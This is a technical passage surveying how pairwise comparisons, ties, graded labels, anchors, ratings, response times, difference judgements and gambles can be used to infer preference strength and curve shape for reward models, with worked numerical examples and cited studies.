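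With a rich enough supply of lists, we can build the scale without knowing the link function. To find the number of tips halfway in utility between 5 and 20, we look for a list that loses to the 20-tip list as often as it beats the 5-tip list. Equal win rates mean equal utility gaps, even if we don't know how large a gap each win rate corresponds to. Repeating the search within each half gives quarters, then eighths. We can then find the link function by plotting win rates against these distances. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, note that under such conditions the utility function is unique up to a linear transformation, which leaves only the zero and the unit to choose.

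With few options, choice frequencies constrain the scale much less. If A beats C more often than it beats B, and beats B more often than B beats C, the gap from A to B must be larger than the gap from B to C. Without a link function, we can't infer anything more from these three options, so B could lie anywhere in the lower half of the range between C and A.

The midpoint method gives the wrong answer for Ben. In both versions of his noise, his win rates depend only on the ratio of the two amounts, and so only on the difference between their logarithms. He therefore satisfies Debreu's conditions, his midpoint between 5 and 20 is 10, and the method returns a logarithmic utility even though his utility is linear. Debreu's theorem gives a scale, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, on which equal win rates correspond to equal distances. Calling that scale utility still assumes that the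 noise is the same at both ends.

Winsberg and Ramsay (1981), in *Analysis of Pairwise Preference Data Using Integrated B-Splines*, developed a practical way to fit an open link function for short lists of options. They built the curve from a few overlapping bumps called B-splines, which are never negative. The link function is the running total of the area under the bumps from left to right, so it never decreases. They estimated the heights of the bumps and the scores of the options together by maximum likelihood.

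The analyst must still assume that the win rate depends on the difference between two scores. Winsberg and Ramsay also set the average score to zero and fixed the range of the scores, because stretching the scores and the curve together has almost no effect on the predictions. The analyst also chooses where the pieces of the curve join, though moving these points made little difference in Winsberg and Ramsay's trials.

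The method was tested on two datasets. In one, 148 people gave their preferences for every pair among nine vegetables. In the other, one person judged which of two weights was heavier, 100 times for each pair. All three models (Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and the spline) fitted the weight judgements acceptably. On the vegetables, a significance test rejected all three, and the spline's predictions missed the observed proportions by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.2 for Bradley–Terry and 3.4 for Thurstone.

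So the curve was probably not the main problem with the vegetable data. All three models pool 148 people into one scale and assume that only differences matter, and either assumption could be at fault. Winsberg and Ramsay also report that Mosteller analysed the same data in 1958 with five different curves and found that the scores hardly changed. This is some evidence that the choice between a logistic and a normal link matters little, but it doesn't address Ben's case, because every curve Mosteller tried assumed the same noise for every pair.

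### Where differences fail

Davidson and Marschak note that people always choose six cents over five, and always choose a large sum over nothing. If equal win rates implied equal utility gaps, one extra cent would add as much utility as the large sum. They therefore excluded from their theory any set of options in which one always beats another. Ryan reports that difference models fail more generally when one option is visibly worse in some respect and better in none, because people rarely choose it even if the loss is slight. For example, if two chat responses are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, 98% of readers might pick the one without it, but the difference in value is smaller than a 98% win rate between two unrelated answers would suggest.

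The statistician Savage described the opposite case, which Baccelli and Mongin retell. A boy barely prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and barely prefers a fancier bicycle to the pony, but he takes the fancier bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he makes each of the close choices 55% of the time, Bradley–Terry scores predict that he makes this last choice only 60% of the time. A spline could fit all three choices by rising steeply just beyond the small score gap, but the same steep curve would then apply to every other pair of toys.

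Similar options are easier to compare than dissimilar ones, so how often a person wavers between two options depends on more than how close they are in value. Baccelli and Mongin deny that choice frequencies measure how much more a person wants one thing than another. Their main argument is that the conditions used to derive scales from choice frequencies concern only how often people choose each option, so they give no reason to read differences on those scales as strength of preference. They add that theorists devised random-choice models for people who have no stable ordering, or who make errors in following one. It would be odd to credit such people with a precise ordering of preference differences.

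Given that argument, the link needs evidence. The memory study provides a little, since its raters repeated their stronger verdicts more often. This supports reading a higher win rate as a stronger preference, but it is far from enough to show that a gap of two logits means a preference twice as strong as a gap of one.

### Raters with limited attention

Reward models depend on raters who have little time, and their noise may vary from pair to pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A well-written medical answer with a wrong dose in its fourth paragraph may split raters evenly against a correct answer, although the difference between them is large. The model adds two quantities to the Bradley–Terry rule:

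log-odds that A beats B = default + attention × (utility of A − utility of B)

Attention is zero or positive and may differ for every pair. The default is a tendency to choose one option regardless of the utility gap, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. Xing motivates the equation with economic theories in which people stop examining options when further effort isn't worth it, but treats it as a simplified model and doesn't fully derive it.

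If defaults and attention can take any value for any pair, any set of utilities can fit any set of win rates. In the previous section's example, A beat B 73% of the time, B beat C 73% and A beat C 88%, which gives log-odds of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.99. Suppose the true order is reversed, with utilities of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and attention is 1 for every pair. Defaults of 1.99, 1.99 and 3.99 in favour of the winners then reproduce all three win rates. Raters would have to be extraordinarily biased towards the worse options, but we can't rule that out from the choices alone.

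Removing the defaults rules out the reversed order but little else. Xing proves that any utilities that agree with the majority on every pair still fit, given a suitable level of attention for each pair. For example, utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce the same win rates if attention is 0.99 for A against B, 0.11 for B against C and 0.20 for A against C. As with the perfect rater, we can learn only the order of the options.

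Uneven attention can even make a Bradley–Terry fit rank options in the wrong order. In an example adapted from Xing, A is the best option and C the worst. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%, so the majority is right about every pair. If raters compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. When all pairs appear equally often, Bradley–Terry scores follow the total number of wins, so the fit ranks B first.

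In practice, attention varies within limits, and knowing even rough limits recovers some information about the relative spacing of the options' utilities. In the three-option data, the two 73% results have equal log-odds, so the two utility gaps are inversely proportional to the attention levels. If attention differs by at most a factor of two between pairs, B must lie between a third and two thirds of the way from C to A. If it can differ by up to a factor of six, B may lie anywhere from 14% to 86% of the way.

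People can differ sixfold in how strongly their choices respond to the same gap between options. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. The slope linking the gap to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive, so at a gap of one unit, the first chose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94%. If all 25 people judged the same pairs, the pooled win rates would still depend only on the gap. In preference datasets, different raters usually judge different pairs, so their differences in sensitivity distort some estimated gaps more than others.

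The bar task also provides evidence of defaults. Each additional second that people spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing that bar, nearly as much as one step of true quality. People may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so this doesn't prove that gaze affects choice. Judging angles also differs from judging answers, and attention may vary more or less when people read.

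For chat responses, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena. If attention varied erratically from pair to pair, the log-odds gap from chatbot A to B plus the gap from B to C would differ from the gap from A to C, and no set of scores could reproduce the log-odds. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, this kind of inconsistency made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The excess was statistically significant, but it shrank when ties counted as half a win for each side, and mixing different voters and prompts could also have caused it, so erratic attention is at most a minor problem in these pooled votes.

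This result limits only irregular distortions. Ben's noise grows steadily with the amount, so his choices add up perfectly on a logarithmic scale. The effect of a default can add up too. If voters favour chatbots with a familiar format, and the bias between any two chatbots equals the difference in their formats' appeal, Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes exactly but count that appeal as quality. A test of fit can't detect either distortion, so detection requires evidence from outside the choices, such as response times, which carried some information about the size of the gap in the bar task.

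## What else can people be asked besides which option is better?

We can convert win rates into distances between utilities only by assuming something about noise. Richer questions can supply some of the missing information, but they usually require their own assumptions. In the previous section's example, Ana's utility is the logarithm of the number of useful tips in an answer, and Ben's is the number itself. Their choices look almost the same, and they match exactly if Ben misjudges the number of tips in each answer by a random percentage. A question tells us something new about strength of preference if Ana and Ben would answer it differently.

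### Ties and "slightly better"

The smallest change is to let raters say that two responses are equally good. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds one number to Bradley–Terry, a threshold τ that a response's perceived lead must exceed before the rater picks it. With scores a and b and the logistic curve F,

P(A wins) = F(a − b − τ)

P(B wins) = F(b − a − τ)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If τ is 0.5, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time, and responses 3 logits apart tie 5% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the gap is small, which a single forced choice would hide.

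Davidson's 1970 model treats a tie as a third option under the Luce rule, with a strength proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths. The choice of model matters if engineers discard ties. Under Davidson's model, the odds of A against B among the decided comparisons are still exp(a − b), so discarding ties wastes data but doesn't bias the scores. Under the Rao–Kupper model with τ = 0.5, discarding ties inflates a gap of 1 logit to 1.23 and a gap of 3 to 3.45.

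Graded answers need more thresholds. Suppose raters have five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 logits. The rater perceives the true gap plus logistic noise and reports the grade whose interval it falls in:

| True gap | Much worse | Slightly worse | Same | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 20% | 35% | 27% |
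| 3 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 19% | 73% |

Statisticians call this an ordered logit model. As before, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label, which is now a grade. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this loss to train reward models on seven grades, and they learn the thresholds together with the reward network. Engineers had previously picked the numbers for each grade by hand. The Llama 2 developers, for instance, tried requiring a lead of 3, 2, 1 or 0 points depending on the grade.

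Learning the scores and thresholds together creates a problem like that of the undefeated option. If the network places every training comparison in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squared thresholds, which keeps the scale finite. They also find that making the thresholds symmetric around zero usually works better than leaving them free.

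To see whether joint learning matters, they trained a reward model with each of three existing methods, froze it, and then fitted thresholds to its score gaps. They tested the models on 448 comparisons that people had graded for the HelpSteer2 dataset. The joint model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the best frozen model, and came within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7%. Picking one of the seven grades at random would be exactly right 14% of the time.

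Some of the frozen models' errors may come from fitting their thresholds to the training comparisons. A network partly memorises these, so its score gaps are probably wider on them than on new comparisons. Thresholds fitted to held-out data might have done better. The joint model also overfitted, predicting 60.2% of grades exactly on its training set.

The advantage was less clear when only the order of the responses counted. Two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, test whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The mirrored version had the best overall result in 7 of the 12 combinations of these benchmarks with two training datasets and three base models. When it was wrong on RewardBench, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley–Terry. But the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scores, so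 part of this improvement may only reflect a smaller scale.

Grades can distinguish Ana from Ben. Suppose both compare 5 tips with 10 and then 50 tips with 100, and Ben's noise is normal and grows in proportion to the length of the list. Ana picks the longer list as often in the second pair as in the first, and so does Ben, because the ratio of lengths is the same. Ana's grades don't change either. But if Ben says "much better" when the longer list seems to have over 20 more tips, he says it 0.4% of the time for the first pair and 70% of the time for the second. No model with constant noise could fit both his choices and his grades.

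This works only if "much better" stands for a fixed amount of utility. If Ben uses it to mean "more than twice as good", his grades will look like Ana's. Grades replace an assumption about noise with an assumption about what raters mean by their words. The model can correct for some differences in how raters use the grades. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one grade, accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, even when they moved every label, because the thresholds adjusted to the shift. But thresholds can't correct for a rater who means different amounts by the same word in different pairs.

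Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, read grades differently. For them, "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, and "the same" means that 50% would. They suggest writing this into the instructions for raters. If z is the share that a label stands for and p is the model's predicted probability, the loss is

−z × ln p − (1 − z) × ln(1 − p)

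which is the usual cross-entropy loss when z is 0 or 1. The method assumes that, for any pair, the labels average out to the true share. If 80% of people prefer A, for example, raters with three possible labels could say "better" 60% of the time and "the same" 40% of the time, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, graded labels and plain choices have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data both would lead to the same scores. With limited data, graded labels give a tighter guarantee because they are less noisy. Liu and colleagues compare the assumption to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. Raters who guess what other people prefer may be less accurate, since they may lean towards their own taste.

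The two readings conflict for the spelling mistake in the previous section. A rater judging the size of the difference will call the clean response slightly better, while a rater judging what share of people would choose it will call it much better, because nearly everyone would. If a dataset's grades aren't defined, it may contain ratings of both kinds.

### Marking responses against two fixed standards

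Raters can also say whether a single response reaches a certain standard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two such standards, which they call anchors, to fit a Gaussian reward model. This is a Thurstone model in which each response has its own average value r and its own spread s:

P(A beats B) = Φ((r of A − r of B) ÷ √(s² of A + s² of B))

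Fang and colleagues point out that every win rate stays the same if we add a constant to all the averages, or if we multiply all the averages and spreads by the same positive number. These changes affect only the zero and the unit, which training can tolerate. Separating average from spread is harder. Three options have six unknown numbers, or four after we fix the zero and the unit, but only three win rates. With more options the win rates outnumber the unknowns, but Ana and Ben showed how similar the win rates can be when the spreads grow with the averages.

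Anchors settle the matter for each response separately. Let q₁ be the probability that a response passes the lower standard τ₁, and q₂ the probability that it passes the higher standard τ₂. Converting these to normal units gives z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), and then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) ÷ (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the standards are "as good as 5 tips" and "as good as 20 tips", and we label them 0 and 1. Ben's noise is normal and grows with the length of the list. He says a 10-tip list meets the lower standard 84% of the time and the higher one 2% of the time. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −2, so s and r are both one third, and 10 is indeed a third of the way from 5 to 20. For Ana the shares are 92% and 8%, which puts the list halfway and matches her logarithmic utility.

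However, the formula assumes the noise is normal. If Ben instead misjudges lists by a random percentage, the previous section's argument also applies to his standards, so he passes each list as often as Ana does and the formula assigns him Ana's utility. Anchors add information about spread, but we still have to assume a shape for the noise.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which raters had disagreed. None had anchor labels, so the researchers made them by scoring each response with an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge, then setting the standards at a low and a high point in the distribution of scores. Models trained on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench with anchors. Without anchors, the best result was 75.9%, from a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, while the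 Gaussian model reached 73.2% and plain Bradley–Terry 71.7%.

Fang and colleagues report gains on the other datasets too, and they found that using half of the anchor labels worked nearly as well as using all of them. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark. Models trained on the PersonalLLM dataset improved from 59.2% to about 61%, but among models trained on MultiPref, one anchored version scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% for plain Bradley–Terry.

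These results can't show that anchors recovered how much people's judgements vary, because the theory requires the anchor labels to come from the same fluctuating utility as the choices. Here, one AI system produced the labels by applying a cut-off to its own score. The labels also pass on whatever that system learned from its own training data, which could raise accuracy even if the estimated variation is wrong. Human anchor labels would be a fairer test. They would need one judgement per response, which takes little extra effort if the rater has already read the response for a comparison.

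### Ratings alongside comparisons

An ordinary rating is a finer version of an anchor, and people already produce ratings in huge numbers. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine ratings and comparisons in one likelihood by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. The imaginary item's score θ marks the point between a favourable and an unfavourable rating, and the fit estimates it along with the other scores. The probability of a rating t for an item is proportional to

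g(t) × exp(t × (score of item − θ))

where g is the distribution of ratings for an item exactly at θ. With only "like" and "dislike" available, this is a Bradley–Terry comparison with the imaginary item.

The formula shows why ratings are poor at telling excellent items apart. Suppose raters can give any number from −1 to 1, and an item at θ is equally likely to get any of them. An item 1 point above θ then gets an average rating of 0.31, an item 10 points above gets 0.90 and an item 20 points above gets 0.95. The last ten points of quality raise the average rating by only 0.05, although the better of the top two items would almost always win a direct comparison.

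Ratings give the scale a zero point, which comparisons alone can't, so they can show whether the best of four bad answers is worth giving. If a rater applies one standard to every prompt, θ is the same for all of them, and scores can be compared across prompts. But we can't learn the shape of the noise from θ, so like-or-dislike ratings can't distinguish Ana from Ben when Ben errs by random percentages.

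Fageot and colleagues ran simulations with 100 items to see how to divide a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. When both used the same amount of the budget and the items to judge were chosen at random, mixing them didn't help, and comparisons alone were slightly better. Mixing helped after the researchers changed several things at once: each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, accuracy on the best items counted most, a few items were far better than the rest, and the ratings came first so that the comparisons could focus on items that had done well.

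In the most favourable simulation, the items also fell into five known groups. The correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the top items, was about 0.6 with either kind of question alone and above 0.9 with a mix. Any split that gave each kind at least a tenth of the budget did about equally well. But the budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that one person can't realistically rate the same thing many times independently. The simulated raters also followed the model exactly, so the experiment shows when a mix could help, not how people actually rate things.

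How much effort a comparison takes depends on the material. If most of the effort goes into reading a long answer or watching a video, comparing it with something the rater already knows adds little work. For short items, a rating may take one click, while a comparison requires the rater to keep two items in mind.

### How long the choice took

Response times take no extra effort to collect, and people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. In principle, times can separate Ana from Ben even when their choices match exactly. Ana perceives the same gap between 5 and 10 tips as between 50 and 100, so she should take equally long over both pairs. Ben perceives a gap ten times as large in the second pair, so he should decide faster on it. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves a related result. If people decide faster when the perceived gap is larger, the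 distribution of their response times can reveal which option they prefer without any assumption about the shape of the noise.

Reading 150 tips takes longer than reading 15, and some raters read slowly, so response times don't depend only on how strong a preference is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore use only the order of response times, and only within groups where the times are comparable, such as the choices of one rater. They assume that faster choices within a group show stronger preferences, but they don't assume any formula that links seconds to utility.

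Their method sorts the comparisons in a group from the fastest to the slowest and fits a Plackett–Luce model to the order. The items in the ranking are now whole comparisons, and the score of each is the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. A dummy item with a score of 0 always comes last, which pushes every gap above zero and so keeps the information about which response won. If one rater makes two choices and the model gives them gaps of 2 and 1, the probability of the observed order is

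exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(1) + 1) × exp(1) ÷ (exp(1) + 1) = 49%

With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so engineers can mix comparisons that have response times with others that don't.

On simulated choices, the method matched Bradley–Terry on accuracy and recovered distances with 61 to 83% of the data. But the simulations generated response times from the utility gap, so the times were informative by design. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the real response times in MultiPref didn't help. They suspect this is because raters also had to state the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and justify their choice, which added to the recorded time.

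Two other signals in the same dataset did better. Ranking comparisons by how much the four raters agreed improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Ranking them by whether the rater had called the preference "slight" or "clear" improved it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement between raters is a choice frequency based on four votes, so it took four times as many judgements as one vote per pair. As with other choice frequencies, a unanimous vote may reflect an obvious difference rather than a large one.

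### Which of two differences is larger?

Ranking comparisons by speed is an indirect way to find out which preferences are stronger. A rater can also answer that directly: is the improvement from C to B larger than the improvement from B to A? Maximum likelihood difference scaling, which Maloney and Yang introduced in 2003 to study perception, turns such answers into a scale. It assumes that the judge compares the two gaps with some normal noise:

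P(judge says the first gap is larger) = Φ((first gap − second gap) ÷ σ)

The fitted scores and σ are the values that make the answers most probable, usually with the worst option set at 0 and the best at 1. Knoblauch and Maloney later wrote software for this fit. A reward network could be trained with the same likelihood, which uses the difference between two score gaps instead of a single gap.

These answers contain information about spacing even if the judge is perfectly consistent, because each one indicates that one gap is larger than another. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a theorem by Suppes and Winet (1955) under which, given reasonable assumptions, a complete ordering of utility differences determines utility except for its zero and unit. Ana would say that the list with 10 tips is halfway between the lists with 5 and 20. Ben, with normal noise, would be equally likely to call either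 gap larger when the middle list has 12.5 tips on average, because the two gaps are then equal.

Ben's answer was 10 with the midpoint method from the previous section because that method was based on equal win rates. The difference question is directly about the gaps. It still relies on people to judge differences, and someone who thinks "twice as many" each time would name 10 whatever their utility.

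Analysts can at least test the answers for consistency. For example, options A, B and C might be in increasing order of value, and D, E and F likewise. If the step from A to B is larger than the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is larger than the step from E to F, then the step from A to C must be larger than the step from D to F. A judge who breaks this rule more often than noise explains isn't comparing differences on a single scale. Simple choices between options provide no equivalent test of whether the scale measures strength of preference.

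The drawback is that a judge must read three or four responses to give each answer. Ten options in a known order form 120 sets of three and 210 sets of four whose two gaps don't overlap, though a fit needs only some of them. A judge can work through these in one sitting when the options are shades of grey, but would need days for essays.

### Choices between gambles

Another way to measure how good B is compared with A and C is to offer B for certain, or a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If the person values gambles at their average utility, the choice rule is

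P(picks B) = F(u(B) − p × u(A) − (1 − p) × u(C))

Suppose a person can choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If we set u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1, the utility of B is the value of p at which the person has no preference. Say the choice is between 10 tips for certain and a gamble that gives either 20 tips or 5. If their choices are consistent, Ana would switch to the gamble once the chance of 20 tips exceeded one half, and Ben once it exceeded one third. Gambles also distinguish the "worth" and "score" columns of the previous section.

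Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a utility exists for anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions. The person must be able to rank all gambles without cycles, no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it decides the choice, and mixing two gambles with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them. The utility is unique except for its zero and unit. Unlike the Bradley–Terry argument, the proof doesn't need noise, so even a perfectly consistent person's choices between gambles reveal the whole scale.

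This utility describes a person's choices under risk, which may differ from how strongly they like things. Suppose Cara, like Ben, finds every extra tip as welcome as the last, so she names 12.5 as the midpoint between 5 and 20. But she dislikes the risk of getting only 5, so she is indifferent between 10 tips for certain and an even chance of 5 or 20. Her choices between gambles therefore imply Ana's logarithmic utility, even though her judgements of differences imply Ben's linear one. She answers sincerely both times, but her choices between gambles combine her enjoyment of tips with her attitude to risk, and asking her about more gambles won't separate the two.

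Which scale a reward model should use depends on its purpose. A policy gives each user a random draw from many possible responses, so engineers who want to predict which policy Cara would choose for herself need her utility under risk. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system choosing between an action that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. If engineers instead want to add up how much people enjoy the responses, Cara's judgements of differences are more relevant.

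Questions about gambles also have practical drawbacks. People often misjudge probabilities, especially small ones, and it is strange to ask someone whether they would rather have one chat response for certain or a 30% chance of another.

Sometimes raters judge gambles without being told so. Christiano and colleagues scored a video clip by adding up the rewards within it, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the partial return. Under that rule, a clip of someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins is better than a clip of someone who sensibly doesn't buy one. Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge the quality of the decisions instead. They define the regret of an action as the amount by which it lowers the expected total reward, compared with acting as well as possible from that point on, and add it up over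 the clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = F(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

The two rules can favour different clips even when no chance is involved. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car loses any reward during its clip, so the partial return favours the first. The regret rule favours the second because its driver did the best thing possible.

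Choices based on regret can also show more than the order of outcomes. Suppose a safe action leads to B, and a risky one leads to A or C with equal probability. A rater who judges only outcomes and never makes errors can tell us only the order of A, B and C. A rater who judges decisions will prefer the safe action only if B is worth more than the average of A and C, so the choice shows whether B is closer in value to A or to C. Changing the odds narrows down B's position between them. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Choices based on partial return don't guarantee this when raters make no errors.

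They also collected judgements from people who watched clips of a simple grid game. The regret rule predicted these judgements better than partial return did, and the policies trained with it tended to be better. But every action in the game had a fixed result, so the experiment doesn't show whether people judge a gamble by its odds or by how it turned out. This matters for chat assistants too, because a rater who checks only the answer will prefer a confident guess that happens to be correct to an honest "I'm not sure", and a reward model fitted to that choice will give guessing a higher score.

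## Can comparisons recover a preference that levels off?

Gambles and questions about differences give more direct evidence of how much people value things, but most reward models learn only from ordinary choices. Even if those choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule with the same noise for every option, which the section on choice frequencies gave reasons to doubt, we still need to know how many choices it takes to see where a preference curve bends and where it stops rising.

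### A curve that flattens

Take a reader whose utility, in logits, for an answer with x useful tips is

u(x) = 3 × (1 − exp(−x ÷ 4))

Utility starts at 0, and every four extra tips close 63% of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 3. The reader compares answers that differ by four tips:

| Comparison | Utility gap | Reader picks the longer list | Answers needed to rule out a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
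| 4 tips against 0 | 1.90 | 87% | 7 |
| 8 against 4 | 0.70 | 67% | 34 |
| 12 against 8 | 0.26 | 56% | 240 |
| 16 against 12 | 0.09 | 52% | 1,700 |

The last column uses the usual 5% significance test. With n answers, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.5 ÷ √n, so a true share p is 1.96 standard errors from 50% when n = (0.98 ÷ (p − 0.5))². With 1,700 answers, the test detects the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,500. If the reader answers at random one time in ten, the number needed rises from 1,700 to 2,100.

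These figures are for a curve that is still rising slightly. No number of answers can show that a curve is exactly flat. If 1,700 answers split evenly between 12 and 16 tips, the data are still consistent with a gap of almost a tenth of a logit in either direction.

Comparing amounts that are further apart takes fewer choices but gives less specific information. The reader picks 16 tips over 8 in 59% of choices, and about 130 choices are enough to distinguish that rate from chance. They show that utility rises somewhere between 8 and 16, but not where it stops rising. Comparing every amount with an answer containing no tips is worse, because the reader picks 12 tips over none 94.5% of the time and 16 over none 95.0% of the time. Detecting the difference between those two rates would take about 35,000 choices, twenty times as many as comparing 12 and 16 directly.

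As in the kettle example, a straight line also fits the 95%, this time by adding 0.184 logits per tip. For 16 tips against 8, the line predicts 81% and the reader's own curve predicts 59%, so about 20 answers to that question are usually enough to tell them apart. We can therefore detect a bend with few answers if we ask about the right pair, but we need many more to find where the bend ends.

### What each method assumes about the curve

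Raters compare only some amounts, so any curve-fitting method needs an assumption about the amounts in between and beyond. The simplest way to allow a bend is to add a squared term for each quality. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) does this in one of its tests. The score is still a weighted sum, now of x and x², so ordinary logistic regression can fit it. But a parabola can't level off. The one closest to the reader's true utilities at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 tips peaks at about 13 tips and then falls. It predicts that the reader prefers 12 tips to 16 in 55% of choices, and it gives 24 tips a lower score than 4.

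**Gaussian processes.** A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which smooth curves are more probable than jagged ones. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses one to learn what people want from a robot. Its starting assumption is that the scores of two options have a correlation of exp(−θ × D²), where D is the distance between their features. With θ = 0.02, the scores of 4 and 8 tips have a correlation of 0.73 and those of 4 and 16 tips a correlation of 0.06, so answers about 4 tips are informative about 8 tips but provide little information about 16.

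They then multiply the probability of each curve by the probability it gives the observed choices, assuming Thurstone's normal noise. The result has no simple formula, so they find the most probable curve and estimate the uncertainty from the sharpness of the peak around it. They give one reference option a score of 0 to fix the zero of the scale.

Bıyık and colleagues have a robot play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the user. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to every target, while their Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot. They report that the Gaussian process learned from fewer comparisons than the alternatives they tried, though they assume that the number of features is small.

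The smoothness assumption rounds off sharp thresholds and also determines the predictions beyond the data. If nobody has compared answers with more than 16 tips, the predicted score for 40 tips drops back to about 0. When the reference option is an empty answer, this means that 40 tips are predicted to be worth no more than none, although the prediction is marked as very uncertain.

A decision tree splits the options into boxes by simple rules, such as "more than 6 tips", and gives every option in a box the same reward. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, fit trees to comparisons of simulated aircraft manoeuvres. They first fit a Bradley–Terry score to each whole manoeuvre and divide it evenly over the manoeuvre's time steps. A box's reward is the average score of all the time steps that fall in it. If one manoeuvre scores 0.2 per step and spends 30 steps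 in a box, and another scores 0.8 per step and spends 10 steps there, the box's reward is 0.35.

To grow the tree, Bewley and colleagues try every threshold on every feature and keep the split that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. They then remove splits that contribute little. The final trees have about 20 boxes, few enough for a person to read, and were broadly competitive with neural networks in the team's experiments.

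A tree seems well suited to plateaus because its reward is constant within each box, but this way of counting errors discourages them by treating a predicted tie as a mistake. If people compared single answers rather than long manoeuvres, a tree that put answers with 12 and 16 tips in the same box would get every comparison between them wrong. Separating them would remove about half of those errors even if the reader were indifferent. Only the penalty on the number of boxes discourages this split.

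We can also draw the curve as straight lines between chosen amounts, called breakpoints, and estimate how much utility each piece adds. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) start with every list of non-negative increments that adds up to 1 and use each answer to rule out the lists that contradict it. Because they assume that more is never worse, they already take 8 tips to be at least as good as 4, so they ask about gambles instead.

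If 16 tips have a utility of 1, each successive group of four tips adds 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 for this reader. A reader who never errs prefers 4 tips for certain to an even chance of 16 or nothing, so the first increment is more than 0.5. The same reader prefers a 75% chance of 16 to the certain 4, so the increment is less than 0.75. Each further question halves the range, and ten questions in all narrow it to about a thousandth. Wei and colleagues prove that the error across all the increments shrinks by a constant factor each round, and they add breakpoints along the way to fit smoother curves.

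The guarantee requires answers without errors. With Bradley–Terry noise, the reader would choose the gamble in that first question about 40% of the time, and the cut would then permanently discard the true curve. Wei and colleagues describe alternatives that tolerate mistakes, including methods that allow a limited number of inconsistent answers and a 2026 maximum-likelihood method by Chen and Liu. Chen and Liu's method can require the curve to rise at a decreasing rate. This requirement stabilises the fit, but it assumes diminishing returns, so the analyst can't cite the fit as evidence of them.

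**Calibrated features.** In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask people about one quality at a time. For example, a person compares two situations with a robot and says which one better respects the need to stay away from the stove, or that the two are equivalent. When the stove is off, all distances are equivalent. A network learns from these answers how to transform the raw distance. A simple reward function takes the transformed distance as input and learns from ordinary preferences how much it matters.

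If people can answer "equivalent", they can report a plateau directly. Training treats that answer as a 50/50 preference, which the reward model fits best by giving both situations the same value. A handful of these answers can therefore make the learned reward flat over a range that would take thousands of forced choices to measure. The result depends on what people mean by "equivalent", since someone might use it for a difference too small to bother with.

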